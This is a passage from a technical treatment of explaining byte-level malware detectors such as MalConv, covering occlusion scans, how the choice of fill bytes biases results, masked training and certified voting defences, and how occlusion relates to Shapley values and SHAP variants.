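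Suppose a file has a logit of 12 and a single 2,048-byte region accounts for 8 of it. Hiding the region leaves a logit of 4, or a probability of 0.982, so the file is still classified as malware. The test would show no effect even though the evidence is highly concentrated. It would also show no effect if the evidence were spread evenly and the region accounted for 0.06. The few files that escaped detection were near the threshold, which is consistent with either concentrated or evenly spread evidence, because a small drop is enough to change the classification of such a file.

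Margins this wide do occur. In their paper on non-negative networks, Fleshman and colleagues found that MalConv's output rounded to exactly 1.0 for 4.6% of a sample of 1,000 malicious files. With 32-bit numbers, that corresponds to a logit above about 17. The learned models also raised more false alarms than any of the antivirus products, which suggests that their thresholds were more favourable to a malware verdict. This can't fully explain the products' larger losses, since AV1 detected nearly all the malware and still lost the most.

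The result for MalConv is weaker evidence than the result for the n-gram model, because the search was not used to find MalConv's own most important region. Demetrio and colleagues found that MalConv gives more weight to the headers than to the code. The n-gram model ignores position, so the two models may well depend on different bytes. Running the same search on MalConv would have taken 18 more queries for a million-byte file.

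Hiding one region at a time also leaves it unclear why a verdict stays the same. The verdict may rest on many weak pieces of evidence, or two regions may each be enough to produce it, and only one was hidden. Fleshman and colleagues did not hide several regions together, so they could not distinguish between these cases.

Random fill may also have pushed scores toward "malicious". Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, ran an ordinary MalConv on test files with 10% to 40% of their bytes corrupted. At 40%, its detection rate for malware was 100%, up from 99.3% on intact files, but its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 98.1% to 58.9%. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that false alarms rose from about 2% of harmless files to about 68%. The 2018 occlusion test could not have detected such a shift, because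 it used only malicious files and counted only those that escaped detection. The comparison is limited because the 2018 study overwrote a far smaller part of each file. Its harmless fill also left MalConv's detection rate almost unchanged, so random fill alone probably does not explain the result.

### When the hidden bytes were the malicious part

A detector may be right to stop flagging a file if the hidden bytes contained the malicious code. Fleshman and colleagues give several replies to this objection. They argue that an adversary who knows which region matters could try to rewrite it while keeping its function, so the weakness is still useful to know about. They also consider it unlikely that all of a program's malicious content lies in one small region, and cite the learned models' steady verdicts under occlusion as support. Finally, they compare an occluded program to malware with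 bugs, which still has a malicious purpose and is worth detecting even if it fails to run.

Relying on the models' verdicts is partly circular, because a model that still returns "malware" after occlusion may be responding to signs that accompany malicious code, such as an unusual header, rather than the code itself. The comparison with buggy malware is more convincing, but it concerns what a detector should report, not whether the occluded file could still do harm. Nobody ran the files to check.

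### Evidence since 2018

Later work supports the narrow finding that hiding about two kilobytes of a file rarely changes a learned model's classification. It gives less support to the explanation that the evidence is spread widely through the file. How widely it is spread varies with the network, its training and the type of malware.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from detectors that classify pieces of a file separately and combine the results by majority vote. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, trained MalConv on single chunks drawn from random positions in programs of up to one megabyte. With 512-byte chunks, the vote was right on 96.06% of test files, compared with 96.96% for a MalConv that read each file whole. As the MalConv team had found in 2017, a single chunk is a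 poor guide to whether a file is malicious, but the vote corrects most of the errors.

Voting also allows a guarantee that no occlusion scan can give. A contiguous change of *p* bytes touches at most

Δ = ⌈p / z⌉ + 1

chunks of *z* bytes each. At worst, every one of them switches from "malware" to "harmless", which reduces the lead by 2Δ votes. A file of 1,000,000 bytes has 1,954 chunks of 512 bytes, and a 2,048-byte window touches at most five of them. A lead of ten votes is therefore enough to guarantee that no such window can change the verdict, whatever its position and fill. For changes covering 1% of the file, Gibert and colleagues could guarantee a correct verdict on 95.36% of files. The figure was 93.49% for changes covering 10% of the file and 62.49% for 40%.

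These results show that many parts of a typical file contain information about its class, but not that an ordinary MalConv uses that information. The vote limits each chunk's influence by design, whereas a network that reads the whole file can rely on whichever part makes classification easiest. Gibert and colleagues say that such networks tend to learn accidental features of the headers.

Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DRSM*, found that classification was less accurate with smaller pieces. They divided MalConv's two-megabyte input into separate windows and again took a majority vote. Accuracy was 98.18% with four windows, close to the 98.61% of an ordinary MalConv, but fell to 93.3% with 16 and 90.24% with 24. They attribute the decline to windows containing too few malicious features for a stable prediction. Even the smallest windows, at about 87,000 bytes, were far larger than the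 chunks that Gibert and colleagues used. The two teams trained on different files and in different ways, so piece size alone cannot explain the difference between their results.

The 0.13% figure measures resistance to one kind of blind change and does not show that the models are robust in general. Bytes chosen for the purpose can mislead a model more effectively than random or borrowed ones. Demetrio and colleagues changed MalConv's verdict on 52 of 60 malicious files by altering a very small part of each, and Fleshman and colleagues found in their other 2018 paper that nearly all files could escape both learned models when the adversary knew the weights. Evidence for malware may still be dispersed in such files, since a small region can add strong evidence of harmlessness without removing any evidence for malware.

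Training can change how widely the evidence is spread across a file, even when the network's design stays the same. Coull and Gardner computed SHAP values for the WannaCry worm with three versions of their deeper network. In the version trained on the smaller data set, evidence for malware came from segments throughout the input. In a version trained on more data with dropout, it came from a few segments tied to a handful of structures in the file. The smaller-data version had the higher F1 score, 0.943 against 0.869. For malware, first-layer activity was concentrated near the start of the file in the smaller-data version and more spread out in the version with dropout, so strong activity was a poor guide to where the evidence was.

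Occlusion results also differ between malware families. In the image-based study by Brosolo and colleagues, occlusion maps and SHAP both highlighted the same spot in the PE header for the AntiFW family. The header seems to be the only part of these files that is not obfuscated, which leaves the network little else to use. For another family, Elkern, the occlusion maps showed no distinct region.

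## What the hidden bytes are replaced with

A score drop compares the intact file with one particular altered copy, and the fill is part of that copy. The same window can have a large drop with zeros as the fill and none with random bytes, and both values are correct. For window *j* and two fills *q* and *r*, the difference between the drops is

D_q(j) − D_r(j) = f(x with *r* in window *j*) − f(x with *q* in window *j*)

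When two maps of the same file are compared, the score of the intact file cancels out, so any difference between them at a given position comes entirely from the classifier's response to the two fills there.

Other fields have the same problem. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) replaces the usual zero or mean baseline with real states similar to the one under study, which changes the map even though the network and method stay the same. According to the paper, neither map is wrong, because "only the question differs". It also warns that a variable may look important only because its value is far from the baseline. With bytes, a region can look unimportant because it matches the baseline. If the fill is zeros, occluding a region that already consists of zeros leaves the file unchanged, so the drop is always zero, however much the classifier relies on that region.

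### What each fill adds to the file

Zero bytes are common in Windows programs, for example in slack bytes, so a malware classifier's training data contains many of them. They are rare in text files and suggest that a file isn't text. When zeros replace part of a text file, a file-type classifier may therefore change its answer because of the zeros rather than the loss of the original bytes.

Random bytes look like compressed or encrypted data. A window of 2,048 random bytes has an entropy of about 7.9 bits per byte, out of a maximum of 8. Packed programs look similar, and in many training sets most packed programs are malware. When Fleshman and colleagues compressed their test files with UPX, a common packer, MalConv's accuracy on harmless programs fell from 90.7% to 68.1%. Random fill may therefore raise the malware score and mask a real drop from hiding the original bytes. This evidence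 is indirect, because a packer also hides the original code and adds its own. But the test by Giri and colleagues, in which corrupted bytes caused many false alarms, also suggests that random fill can raise the score.

The padding token comes closest to removing the bytes. In training, however, it appears only after the end of a file, never in the middle. A file on disk also can't contain its value, 256, so using it requires direct access to the network's input, which isn't possible with a commercial scanner that accepts only files.

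Bytes copied from another file are realistic in themselves, but they contain evidence of that file's class. Replacing the hidden bytes with harmless ones, as in the 2018 occlusion test, can both remove evidence of malware and add evidence that the file is harmless. Averaging the results over many donor files of both classes reduces this bias, and SHAP commonly does something similar with a set of background data. The copied bytes still may not fit the rest of the file, since a header from one program contains the wrong offsets for another.

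An analyst can also shuffle the bytes in the window, which keeps the frequency of each value and destroys only the order. If the score then drops, the order matters, as it does for machine code and text. An encrypted region looks much the same after shuffling, so the score will usually barely change even if the classifier relies on the region's randomness.

A generative model can write a replacement that fits the rest of the file. This gives the most plausible copy, but may restore the evidence the scan was meant to hide. Every PE file begins with the letters MZ, so a good model would write them back, and the drop would be zero even for a classifier that depends on them. With this fill, the drop measures what a region contributes beyond what the rest of the file already predicts. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff,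 2024) calls such fills conditional. Marginal fills, such as bytes from a random file, ignore the rest of the file to break its connection with the region.

### Is an empty file neutral?

Demetrio and colleagues needed a baseline for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients of the score along a straight line from the baseline to the file. They required that the network give no response to the baseline. They also required the baseline to have low entropy, because otherwise it might happen to mislead the network.

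They considered a file of zeros and an empty file, which for MalConv is a sequence of padding tokens only. Both have low entropy. They chose the empty file, which produced no response from a version of MalConv that reads one megabyte. The same model gave the file of zeros a 20% probability of being malware.

The choice of baseline changes the total that integrated gradients divides up, which is the file's score minus the baseline's. For a program with a score of 0.95, the contributions add up to about 0.95 when the baseline is the empty file and to 0.75 when it is all zeros. Zeros are not a neutral input for this network, because it gives them a score of 0.20.

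Whether the empty file is neutral depends on the definition. In a detector with two classes, a malware probability near zero is a confident verdict of "harmless". Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Back to the Baseline* that a neutral input should give every class nearly the same logit. For a malware detector that means a probability of about 50%, so the file of zeros, at 20%, is closer to neutral than the empty file. The empty file is suited to explaining why a detector raised an alarm at all, and an input that scores near 50% is suited to showing which way each region pushes the verdict. Common fills often don't give nearly equal logits. For most of the baselines Picard and colleagues examined, an image classifier confidently assigned a class to an image made up entirely of that baseline.

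The score of a file made entirely of zeros is also a poor guide to the effect of zeros in one window. Many programs already contain a full block of zeros, and MalConv's max pooling already includes that block's response, so a second such block has no further effect. In those programs, a window of zeros can change the score only by hiding bytes, except in blocks that it only partly covers.

Occlusion avoids one difficulty of integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that the straight line from a zero baseline to the file can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, where nothing constrains the gradients. An occlusion scan evaluates only the file and its occluded copies, not the points between them. But an occluded copy can also be so unlike the training data that its score may be arbitrary.

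### The padding token in MalConv

For the original MalConv, one can work out how far the padding token disturbs the input. All blocks that consist only of padding are identical, so filter *k* gives each of them the same response, p(k). A file shorter than the network's input limit normally ends in such blocks, and p(k) is therefore already among the values from which max pooling picks the largest. If a window covers whole blocks and the fill is padding, the pooled value becomes

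m′(k) = maximum of h(t, k) over all blocks *t* outside the window

With this fill, the dense layer receives the same 128 numbers as it would if the blocks were cut out of the file. Random bytes and bytes from other files can change those numbers, because they can activate a filter more strongly than anything in the original file.

The argument has exceptions. A block that the window covers only partly contains a mixture of bytes and padding, which otherwise occurs in the network's inputs only where a file ends. A file that fills the whole input has no padding of its own. Average pooling includes the response to every padded block instead of keeping only the largest response, and with global channel gating the padding can change the responses to other blocks. In a deeper network like the one Coull and Gardner studied, padding in the middle of a file is a new pattern.

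Even in the original MalConv, the 128 numbers can form an unusual combination. For example, a program with a normal header and almost no code may resemble nothing in the training data, even though the fill itself is harmless.

### False alarms under a sliding mask

Gibert and Manya use padding tokens to fill ByteShield's sliding mask, which is meant to hide bytes that an attacker has inserted to mislead the detector. Each padding token is represented by a vector of eight zeros that stays fixed during training.

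The false alarm rate of a MalConv trained without masks rose from 8.8% to 15.2% as the mask grew, when one masked copy classified as malicious was enough to raise an alarm. Gibert and Manya plot the same network's rate on unmasked files without giving the number, but its F1 score of 0.9855 and detection rate of about 98% imply roughly 1%. The increase with masking is therefore large, either because the masked copies differ from the training data and get unreliable scores, or because the mask hides real evidence that a file is harmless.

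The voting rule inflates the numbers under either reading. With a 10% mask, ByteShield scores about 90 copies of each program. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 8.6% of programs would get at least one. But neighbouring copies hide mostly the same bytes, so their errors are not independent and the true rate per copy must be higher.

The rule also counts only shifts towards "malware", so a copy that wrongly looks harmless has no effect. Detection rose as well, to more than 99% of malware, as one would expect if masking pushed scores in both directions. So the false alarms don't show that padding looks malicious on average.

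Loss of evidence is probably the better explanation for MalConv. A 10% mask on a one-megabyte program hides about 200 blocks and leaves at most two partly covered. If the undefended network handles padding in the usual way, the fully hidden blocks add no signal, so most of the effect must come from losing the original bytes. Gibert and Manya combine both explanations, since they add that the network relied on specific patterns that the mask could hide.

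The fall in false alarms to about 2% after training on masked files shows that the visible part of a harmless program usually contains enough information to recognise it. It doesn't show that the earlier alarms were an artefact, because the ordinary network may have ignored that information and relied on the hidden bytes. If so, its false alarms reflect a real dependence on those bytes.

The published rates are not enough to determine how much each cause contributes. The scores of the individual copies would help, because a loss of specific evidence should produce alarms at particular mask positions, while a general reaction to incomplete files should produce them at almost every position. Partial evidence of this kind exists for the network trained with masks. With a 20% mask, raising the number of copies that must be classified as malicious to trigger an alarm from one to 15 reduced its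 false alarms from 1.92% to 0.43%, so more than three quarters of those alarms came from files with fewer than 15 of their roughly 80 copies classified as malicious.

These rates do not carry over directly to an explanation scan, because its windows are far smaller.

### What image studies found

Most of the research on fills concerns images, where the effects can be severe. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. As they blacked out more squares, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". The network was responding to the pattern of black squares, an effect Jain and colleagues call missingness bias.

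Jain and colleagues also tested how the fill colour affects explanations. They used LIME, an attribution method that hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. They ran it with eight fill colours and compared the most important regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the agreement was hardly better than between random explanations. A vision transformer, which processes an image as separate patches, can leave patches out entirely, and its predictions remained much more stable. Masking whole blocks with padding in MalConv has a similar effect to leaving out patches, but it works because max pooling ignores the padded blocks.

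Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had already tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar input. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the information needed, and the original network's drop in accuracy was a poor measure of what the images had lost. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls.

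Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of ROAR, which is that the retrained network is not the one that the attributions describe. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another source of error. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so pixels with strongly negative attributions stay in the image and the new network can learn from them, which can make a good attribution method look bad. They propose keeping the most important features instead of removing them, and adjusting the existing network instead of training a new one. In the version that needs the least computation, they adjust only the final layer, which keeps the test closer to the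 original model.

Blücher and colleagues compared fills without retraining, combining five fills, four segment counts and two networks into 40 occlusion strategies. They hid image segments at random and measured how long the network's probability for the original class stayed high. The fill mattered most, with a typical variation of 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments and 0.055 for the network. Replacements from a diffusion model, a generative model that fills gaps in an image, kept the probability highest. Patches from other training images, which were realistic but contradicted the rest of the image, made it fall steeply.

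Bytes from a random donor file probably have the same weakness. The measure is harder to transfer, because a high probability after occlusion can have two causes. The copy may still resemble the network's normal inputs, or the fill may have restored the evidence. Picard and colleagues therefore measure separately how much information a fill removes and how far it moves the image from the network's normal inputs. The existing fills they tested that removed information effectively also produced unusual images, and a generative fill did not solve this problem.

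The two groups also disagree about a remedy. Tests of attribution methods often hide features in order of importance, and which method scores best depends on the fill. Blücher and colleagues combined results from hiding the most important features first and hiding the least important first. This reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 strategies from 17 and 23 in the separate tests to seven. Picard and colleagues tried more attribution methods and more fills, and found that some disagreement remained. They propose an artificial image, computed for each network, that leaves the features in its second-to-last layer inactive. *Back to the Baseline* therefore treats the right fill as dependent on the network, which is consistent with MalConv, where padding works well because of the pooling layer.

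*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports that the results of such tests on medical images depended on the replacement value and that there was no clear criterion for choosing one. The paper therefore doesn't treat the tests as a meaningful measure of attribution quality in its setting.

### Training with masks

If the problem is that the classifier hasn't seen occluded copies, one solution is to train it on them. Each time a program comes up in training, ByteShield picks a random position, overwrites a stretch that is a fixed fraction of the file's length with padding tokens, and keeps the original label. The random position contains no information about the class, so it avoids the clue that retraining can introduce in ROAR. The overwriting lengthened an epoch, one pass through the training data, from two hours and 45 minutes to about three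 hours and 12 minutes.

A network trained with masks gives more reliable scores for masked copies, so its occlusion maps should contain fewer artefacts. But the training also teaches it to use whatever evidence remains visible, so hiding a region that was essential to the old network may barely lower the new one's score. The new network's map therefore can't be used to explain why the old one flagged a file, even if the two are equally accurate.

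This objection does not apply if the network in use was itself trained with masks. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train an image classifier from the start on masked and unmasked versions of each image together, and add a penalty when its internal representations of the two versions differ. They fill the masked areas with noise that has the same average and spread as the image, which changes the input less than a solid patch would. The closest equivalent for bytes is to draw random values at the frequencies found in the file.

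Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the classifier unchanged and correct only its output. They collect logits *z* for partly hidden inputs and fit a correction Wz + b that brings the predictions closer to those for the intact inputs. In tests on medical images, text and tables, this often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining did. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial.

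The correction does little for an occlusion scan of a detector with a single logit, because *W* and *b* are then just two numbers. If *W* is positive, the correction rescales and shifts the scores of all occluded copies in the same way, so the order of the windows stays the same. It can remove a constant offset caused by the fill, but it can't separate windows that hide real evidence from windows where the fill happens to cause an unusual response. The training target is also questionable for this purpose because it treats the intact file's verdict as correct for the occluded copy, although the verdict should change when the decisive bytes are hidden.

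### Repeating the scan with several fills

No fill is neutral for every classifier, so the practical solution is to repeat the scan with several fills and report the regions that stand out under all of them. For a malware detector, a reasonable set is zeros, padding tokens where the input allows them, random bytes, and bytes from other programs. Random bytes and bytes from other programs need several draws per window. Running the scan separately with bytes from harmless and malicious programs shows how much the inserted bytes themselves affect the result.

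Suppose the earlier worked example replaced the hidden bytes with zeros, and other fills give these drops in logits for the same program. The numbers are again made up, and most windows behave like window 300.

| Window | Zeros | Padding | Random bytes | Harmless bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 450 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 612 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
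| 975 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

Filling a window with random bytes raises the malware logit by 0.4 at almost every position, and filling it with harmless bytes lowers it by the same amount. These shifts come from the fills. Subtracting each column's median removes them if most windows contain nothing important and the fill has a similar effect everywhere. MalConv nearly meets the second condition because max pooling ignores position.

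After the subtraction, window 0 has drops of 1.7 to 1.9 and window 612 has drops of 0.9 to 1.0, so both survive. Window 975 has drops of −0.3 to −0.5. Because the drop is negative under all four fills, the window probably contains real evidence of harmlessness, and the negative drop with zeros is less likely to be an effect of the fill. Window 450 does not survive because it stands out only when filled with harmless bytes, with a drop of 0.7, perhaps because one donor contained an unusually strong pattern. Testing more donors would show whether the effect was an accident.

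A drop in the classifier's score under several fills is stronger evidence than a large drop under one, but the fills can share an artefact. Almost any fill written over the start of a Windows program destroys its first two bytes, the letters MZ, and a classifier trained only on valid programs may react to that damage in the same way each time. Another scan can test this by leaving those two bytes in place and overwriting the rest of the window. A scan report should therefore list every fill, the number of draws and any bytes left intact. For each region where the score drops under every fill, it should also give the smallest drop and the range.

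## Shapley values and their relation to occlusion

An occlusion scan compares the intact file with copies that each lack one window. Computing a region's Shapley value also involves comparing copies with and without that region, but for every possible combination of the other regions. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture.

### Players, coalitions and the value function

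In a cooperative game with *d* players, any set S of players is a coalition, and the value function v gives each coalition a number. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the profit with that employee minus the profit without, and it can differ from group to group.

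A classifier becomes a game only once someone decides what the players are and what it means for one of them to be absent. For a file, the players can be segments that cover all the bytes without overlapping. The simplest value function is

v(S) = f(the file with its original bytes in the segments of S and the fill everywhere else)

so v(all) is the score of the intact file and v(none) is the score of a file that contains nothing but fill. The Shapley value of segment *i* is

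φ(i) = the sum, over every coalition S without *i*, of (|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) × (v(S with *i*) − v(S))

where |S| is the number of segments in S. The factor with the factorials is a probability. Start from pure fill and restore the segments one at a time in random order. The factor is the chance that exactly the segments in S come before *i*, so φ(i) is the average change in the score when segment *i* returns, taken over all orders. With three segments there are six orders. A given segment comes first in two of them, last in two, and in the middle in two, once after each of the others. The coalition weights are therefore 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the other two segments alone, and 1/3 for both together.

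Shapley values add up to v(all) − v(none), because adding the segments in any order takes the file from pure fill to intact. A segment that never changes v gets zero, and two segments with the same effect in every coalition get the same value. If a game is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with games that are worth 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. In these games, non-members must get zero and the members must share the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines its values too.

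*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and restated the uniqueness theorem for Shapley values in terms of models. It requires that the contributions add up to the prediction, that missing features receive zero, and that the method be consistent. A method is consistent if a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition. Among attributions that describe the prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. The theorem applies to a given value function and does not help in choosing one.

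### Occlusion as the last marginal contribution

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods in the language of cooperative games, including occlusion. If window W is one of the players, its score drop is

v(all) − v(all without W)

which is the marginal contribution of W when it comes last. W is last in one out of every *d* orders, so its drop enters the Shapley value with a weight of 1/d. The 1,000,000-byte program from the earlier worked example has 489 non-overlapping windows of 2,048 bytes, the last of them shorter. The drop makes up about 0.2% of the weight in the Shapley average, and the rest comes from copies in which other windows are missing too.

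The identity holds only if both methods use the same players, the same fill and the same score (logit or probability). Overlapping windows cannot be players in one game, because a byte would belong to two of them. The analyst can set the stride equal to the window size, or treat each 1,024-byte half-window as a player, so that each window removes two players at once.

The two methods agree when contributions simply add, that is, when

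v(S) = v(none) + the sum of a(i) over the segments in S

If the score is a constant plus a separate contribution a(i) from each intact segment *i*, restoring segment *i* changes the score by a(i) in every order. So a(i) is both the segment's Shapley value and the drop in score when it is occluded. The n-gram model in the 2018 robustness study nearly meets this condition. Its logit is a sum of n-gram weights, so segments contribute independently as long as no weighted n-gram occurs in two segments or crosses a boundary, and the fill adds no weighted n-grams.

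If contributions are not additive, the drops need not add up to the total, and one extra query on a file of pure fill can reveal this. In the worked example, the non-overlapping windows have logit drops of 1.8, 1.0 and −0.5, and all the others have zero, for a sum of 2.3. If contributions were additive, the file of pure fill would have a logit of 3.0 − 2.3 = 0.7. Suppose its logit is −4.0 instead. The total to explain is then 7.0, which the Shapley values would divide among the segments, while the drops account for less than a third of it. A match would be weaker evidence of additivity than a mismatch is against it, because interactions can cancel out.

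Covert and colleagues note that occlusion satisfies symmetry, zero and additivity, but its values need not add up to the total. It is also consistent in Lundberg and Lee's sense, because it measures a feature's last marginal contribution, which the consistency condition covers. An occlusion map therefore lacks only one of these formal guarantees, but without it an analyst cannot say that a region accounts for a certain share of the score.

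Sarpong and Commey call occlusion a "single-coalition Shapley estimate" and consider it unbiased when the hidden features are statistically independent of the rest, but independence is not enough. Their own example, f = x₁ × x₂, behaves like the earlier case of encryption and file-opening code. Occlusion gives each input the full score and the Shapley value gives each input half of it, whatever the distribution of the data. The two methods agree if the inputs' effects add in the value function, which depends on the classifier and the fill.

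### Interventional and conditional value functions

Most versions of SHAP replace the missing features with many values instead of one fill. Interventional SHAP, also known as marginal SHAP, takes them from a set of background files without regard to the bytes that remain visible:

v(S) = the average of f(original bytes in S, background bytes elsewhere) over the background files

Conditional SHAP averages only over replacements that fit the visible part, weighted by how likely they are in the data. For example, if the visible headers are typical of a packed program, the missing sections would mostly be filled with random-looking bytes. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

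Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they approximated them by assuming independent features, which gives the interventional version. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose estimator, now uses this version by default. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) describes the debate over the two versions as ongoing.

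Each choice of fill in an occlusion scan has a counterpart among Shapley values. A fixed fill, such as zeros, corresponds to what the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues calls baseline Shapley values. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that averaging Shapley values over single background samples gives the interventional values for the whole background. The same holds for occlusion because a drop is a difference between two values of v, so an occlusion scan that averages over background files measures the last marginal contribution in the interventional game.

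This holds exactly only if each replacement byte comes from the same offset in the background file as the byte it replaces. If the background file is shorter, the padding token replaces any bytes past its end. The 2018 study did not match its harmless bytes to offsets this way, so they define a different game. A generative fill corresponds to conditional SHAP if the generator reproduces the true distribution.

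### Exact values and sampled orders

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score of every coalition, and *d* players form 2ᵈ coalitions. With single bytes as players, a 1,000,000-byte file has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ coalitions, a number with 301,030 digits. With the 489 windows as players, there are still more than 10¹⁴⁷ coalitions. Occlusion requires scoring only one altered copy of the file per player.

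Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact values at about 20 features, which already requires about a million copies of the file. Twenty features are enough when each one is a large segment. A program with one block of headers, six sections and an overlay has eight players and 256 coalitions, so computing its exact Shapley values can take fewer queries than an occlusion scan. These values show how much each section contributes, but not where in the section the evidence lies.

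Shapley values for large segments also cannot be calculated from those for the smaller segments they contain. If a score rises by 1 only when three segments are all present, each segment gets 1/3. If two of them are merged into a single player, that player gets 1/2, rather than the 2/3 the two segments had in total. Shapley values therefore depend on how the file is divided into players, just as occlusion results depend on the window size.

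For finer segments, the simplest estimator uses random orders. For each order, it starts with a copy of the file made entirely of fill, restores the segments one by one, and records how much each one changes the score. A segment's average change over many orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. With 489 segments and a fixed fill, 100 orders require scoring about 48,800 copies. If a segment's contribution varies across orders with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.05.

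For the original MalConv, scoring coalitions takes much less computation if each block's filter responses are stored. When the fill is padding and every segment consists of whole blocks, the stored responses are enough to score any coalition.

### KernelSHAP on segments

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It scores many coalitions and fits the model

v(S) ≈ φ₀ + the sum of φ(i) over the segments in S

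by weighted least squares, where a coalition of size |S| has the weight

(d − 1) / (C × |S| × (d − |S|))

and C is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, so the fit must reproduce both scores exactly, and the contributions add up to the total. With all coalitions in the regression, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice the estimator uses a sample, and in tests by Lundberg and Lee it needed fewer evaluations than direct sampling for similar accuracy.

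Covert and colleagues found that the same regression also produces occlusion drops if all the weight goes to the intact file and the copies with exactly one segment missing. KernelSHAP and occlusion therefore fit the same kind of model to the same value function but weight the copies differently. With 489 segments, KernelSHAP puts about 7% of its weight on partial coalitions on copies with one segment missing, and another 7% on copies with only one segment left.

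The weights are symmetric, so on average half of the segments are missing. This is a serious problem for byte-level classifiers. Fill bytes replace about 0.2% of the file in each occlusion query but often replace much of it in a KernelSHAP query, and the undefended MalConv in the ByteShield study gave many false alarms on heavily masked programs. KernelSHAP can measure interactions that occlusion misses, but it relies much more on scores for inputs unlike the training data.

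If each of 2,000 coalitions is averaged over 100 background files, the classifier must score 200,000 copies. Using a single fill instead of background files reduces this to 2,000 copies, but it changes the value function.

### DeepSHAP and its approximation

DeepSHAP uses the structure of the network to avoid scoring coalitions. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation for the file with its activation for a reference input. Exact Shapley values are easy to calculate for simple components, such as a linear layer, a max pooling step or an activation function with one input. DeepSHAP divides each of a component's Shapley values by the matching input's change from the reference to get a multiplier, then combines the multipliers backwards through the network using the chain rule. With a background set, it repeats this for each reference and averages the results.

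Combining exact values for the parts gives only approximate values for the whole. For example, suppose a unit outputs x₁ + x₂ if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their actual values are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1. DeepSHAP assigns them 2 and −1, but the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, because the negative input has no effect when it is added first. Both pairs add up to the output of 1, so checking the total would not reveal the error. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues accordingly lists DeepSHAP as biased but free of sampling noise.

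In byte-level networks, the method has to start after the embedding layer because the multipliers need numerical inputs. MalConv's gates also multiply two values that depend on the same bytes. Lundberg and Lee do not list products among their simple components, so an implementation needs a separate rule for them.

### GradientSHAP after the embedding layer

Coull and Gardner used GradientSHAP, which averages gradients instead of scoring coalitions. The underlying method, expected gradients, comes from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, who extended integrated gradients from one baseline to many. For each sample, it picks a background input x′ and a random point on the straight line from x′ to the input x. The contribution of feature *i* is

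φ(i) = the average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the gradient of f with respect to feature *i* at that point

The contributions add up to the score of x minus the average score of the background, apart from sampling error.

Bytes are categories, so a gradient with respect to a byte value is meaningless. Coull and Gardner therefore calculated the gradients after the embedding layer, where each byte is a vector of ten numbers, and summed the ten contributions to get one value per byte. They took 1,000 samples with a background of 4,000 programs, half of them malware, and did not use GradientSHAP's optional smoothing. If each sample pairs one program with one point on the line, as in Erion and colleagues' formula, at most 1,000 of the 4,000 programs affect a given explanation.

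The computation is manageable because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the bytes. An occlusion scan of the same 102,400-byte input, with 2,048-byte windows and a stride of 1,024 bytes, uses only 99 occluded copies but has much coarser resolution.

The background determines what the values explain. If it contains equal numbers of malicious and harmless programs, an accurate detector's average score over it is about 0.5. The contributions for a file that scores 0.99 then add up to about 0.49, and they explain why the file looks more malicious than the background. A scan with padding instead tests how the score changes when bytes are missing.

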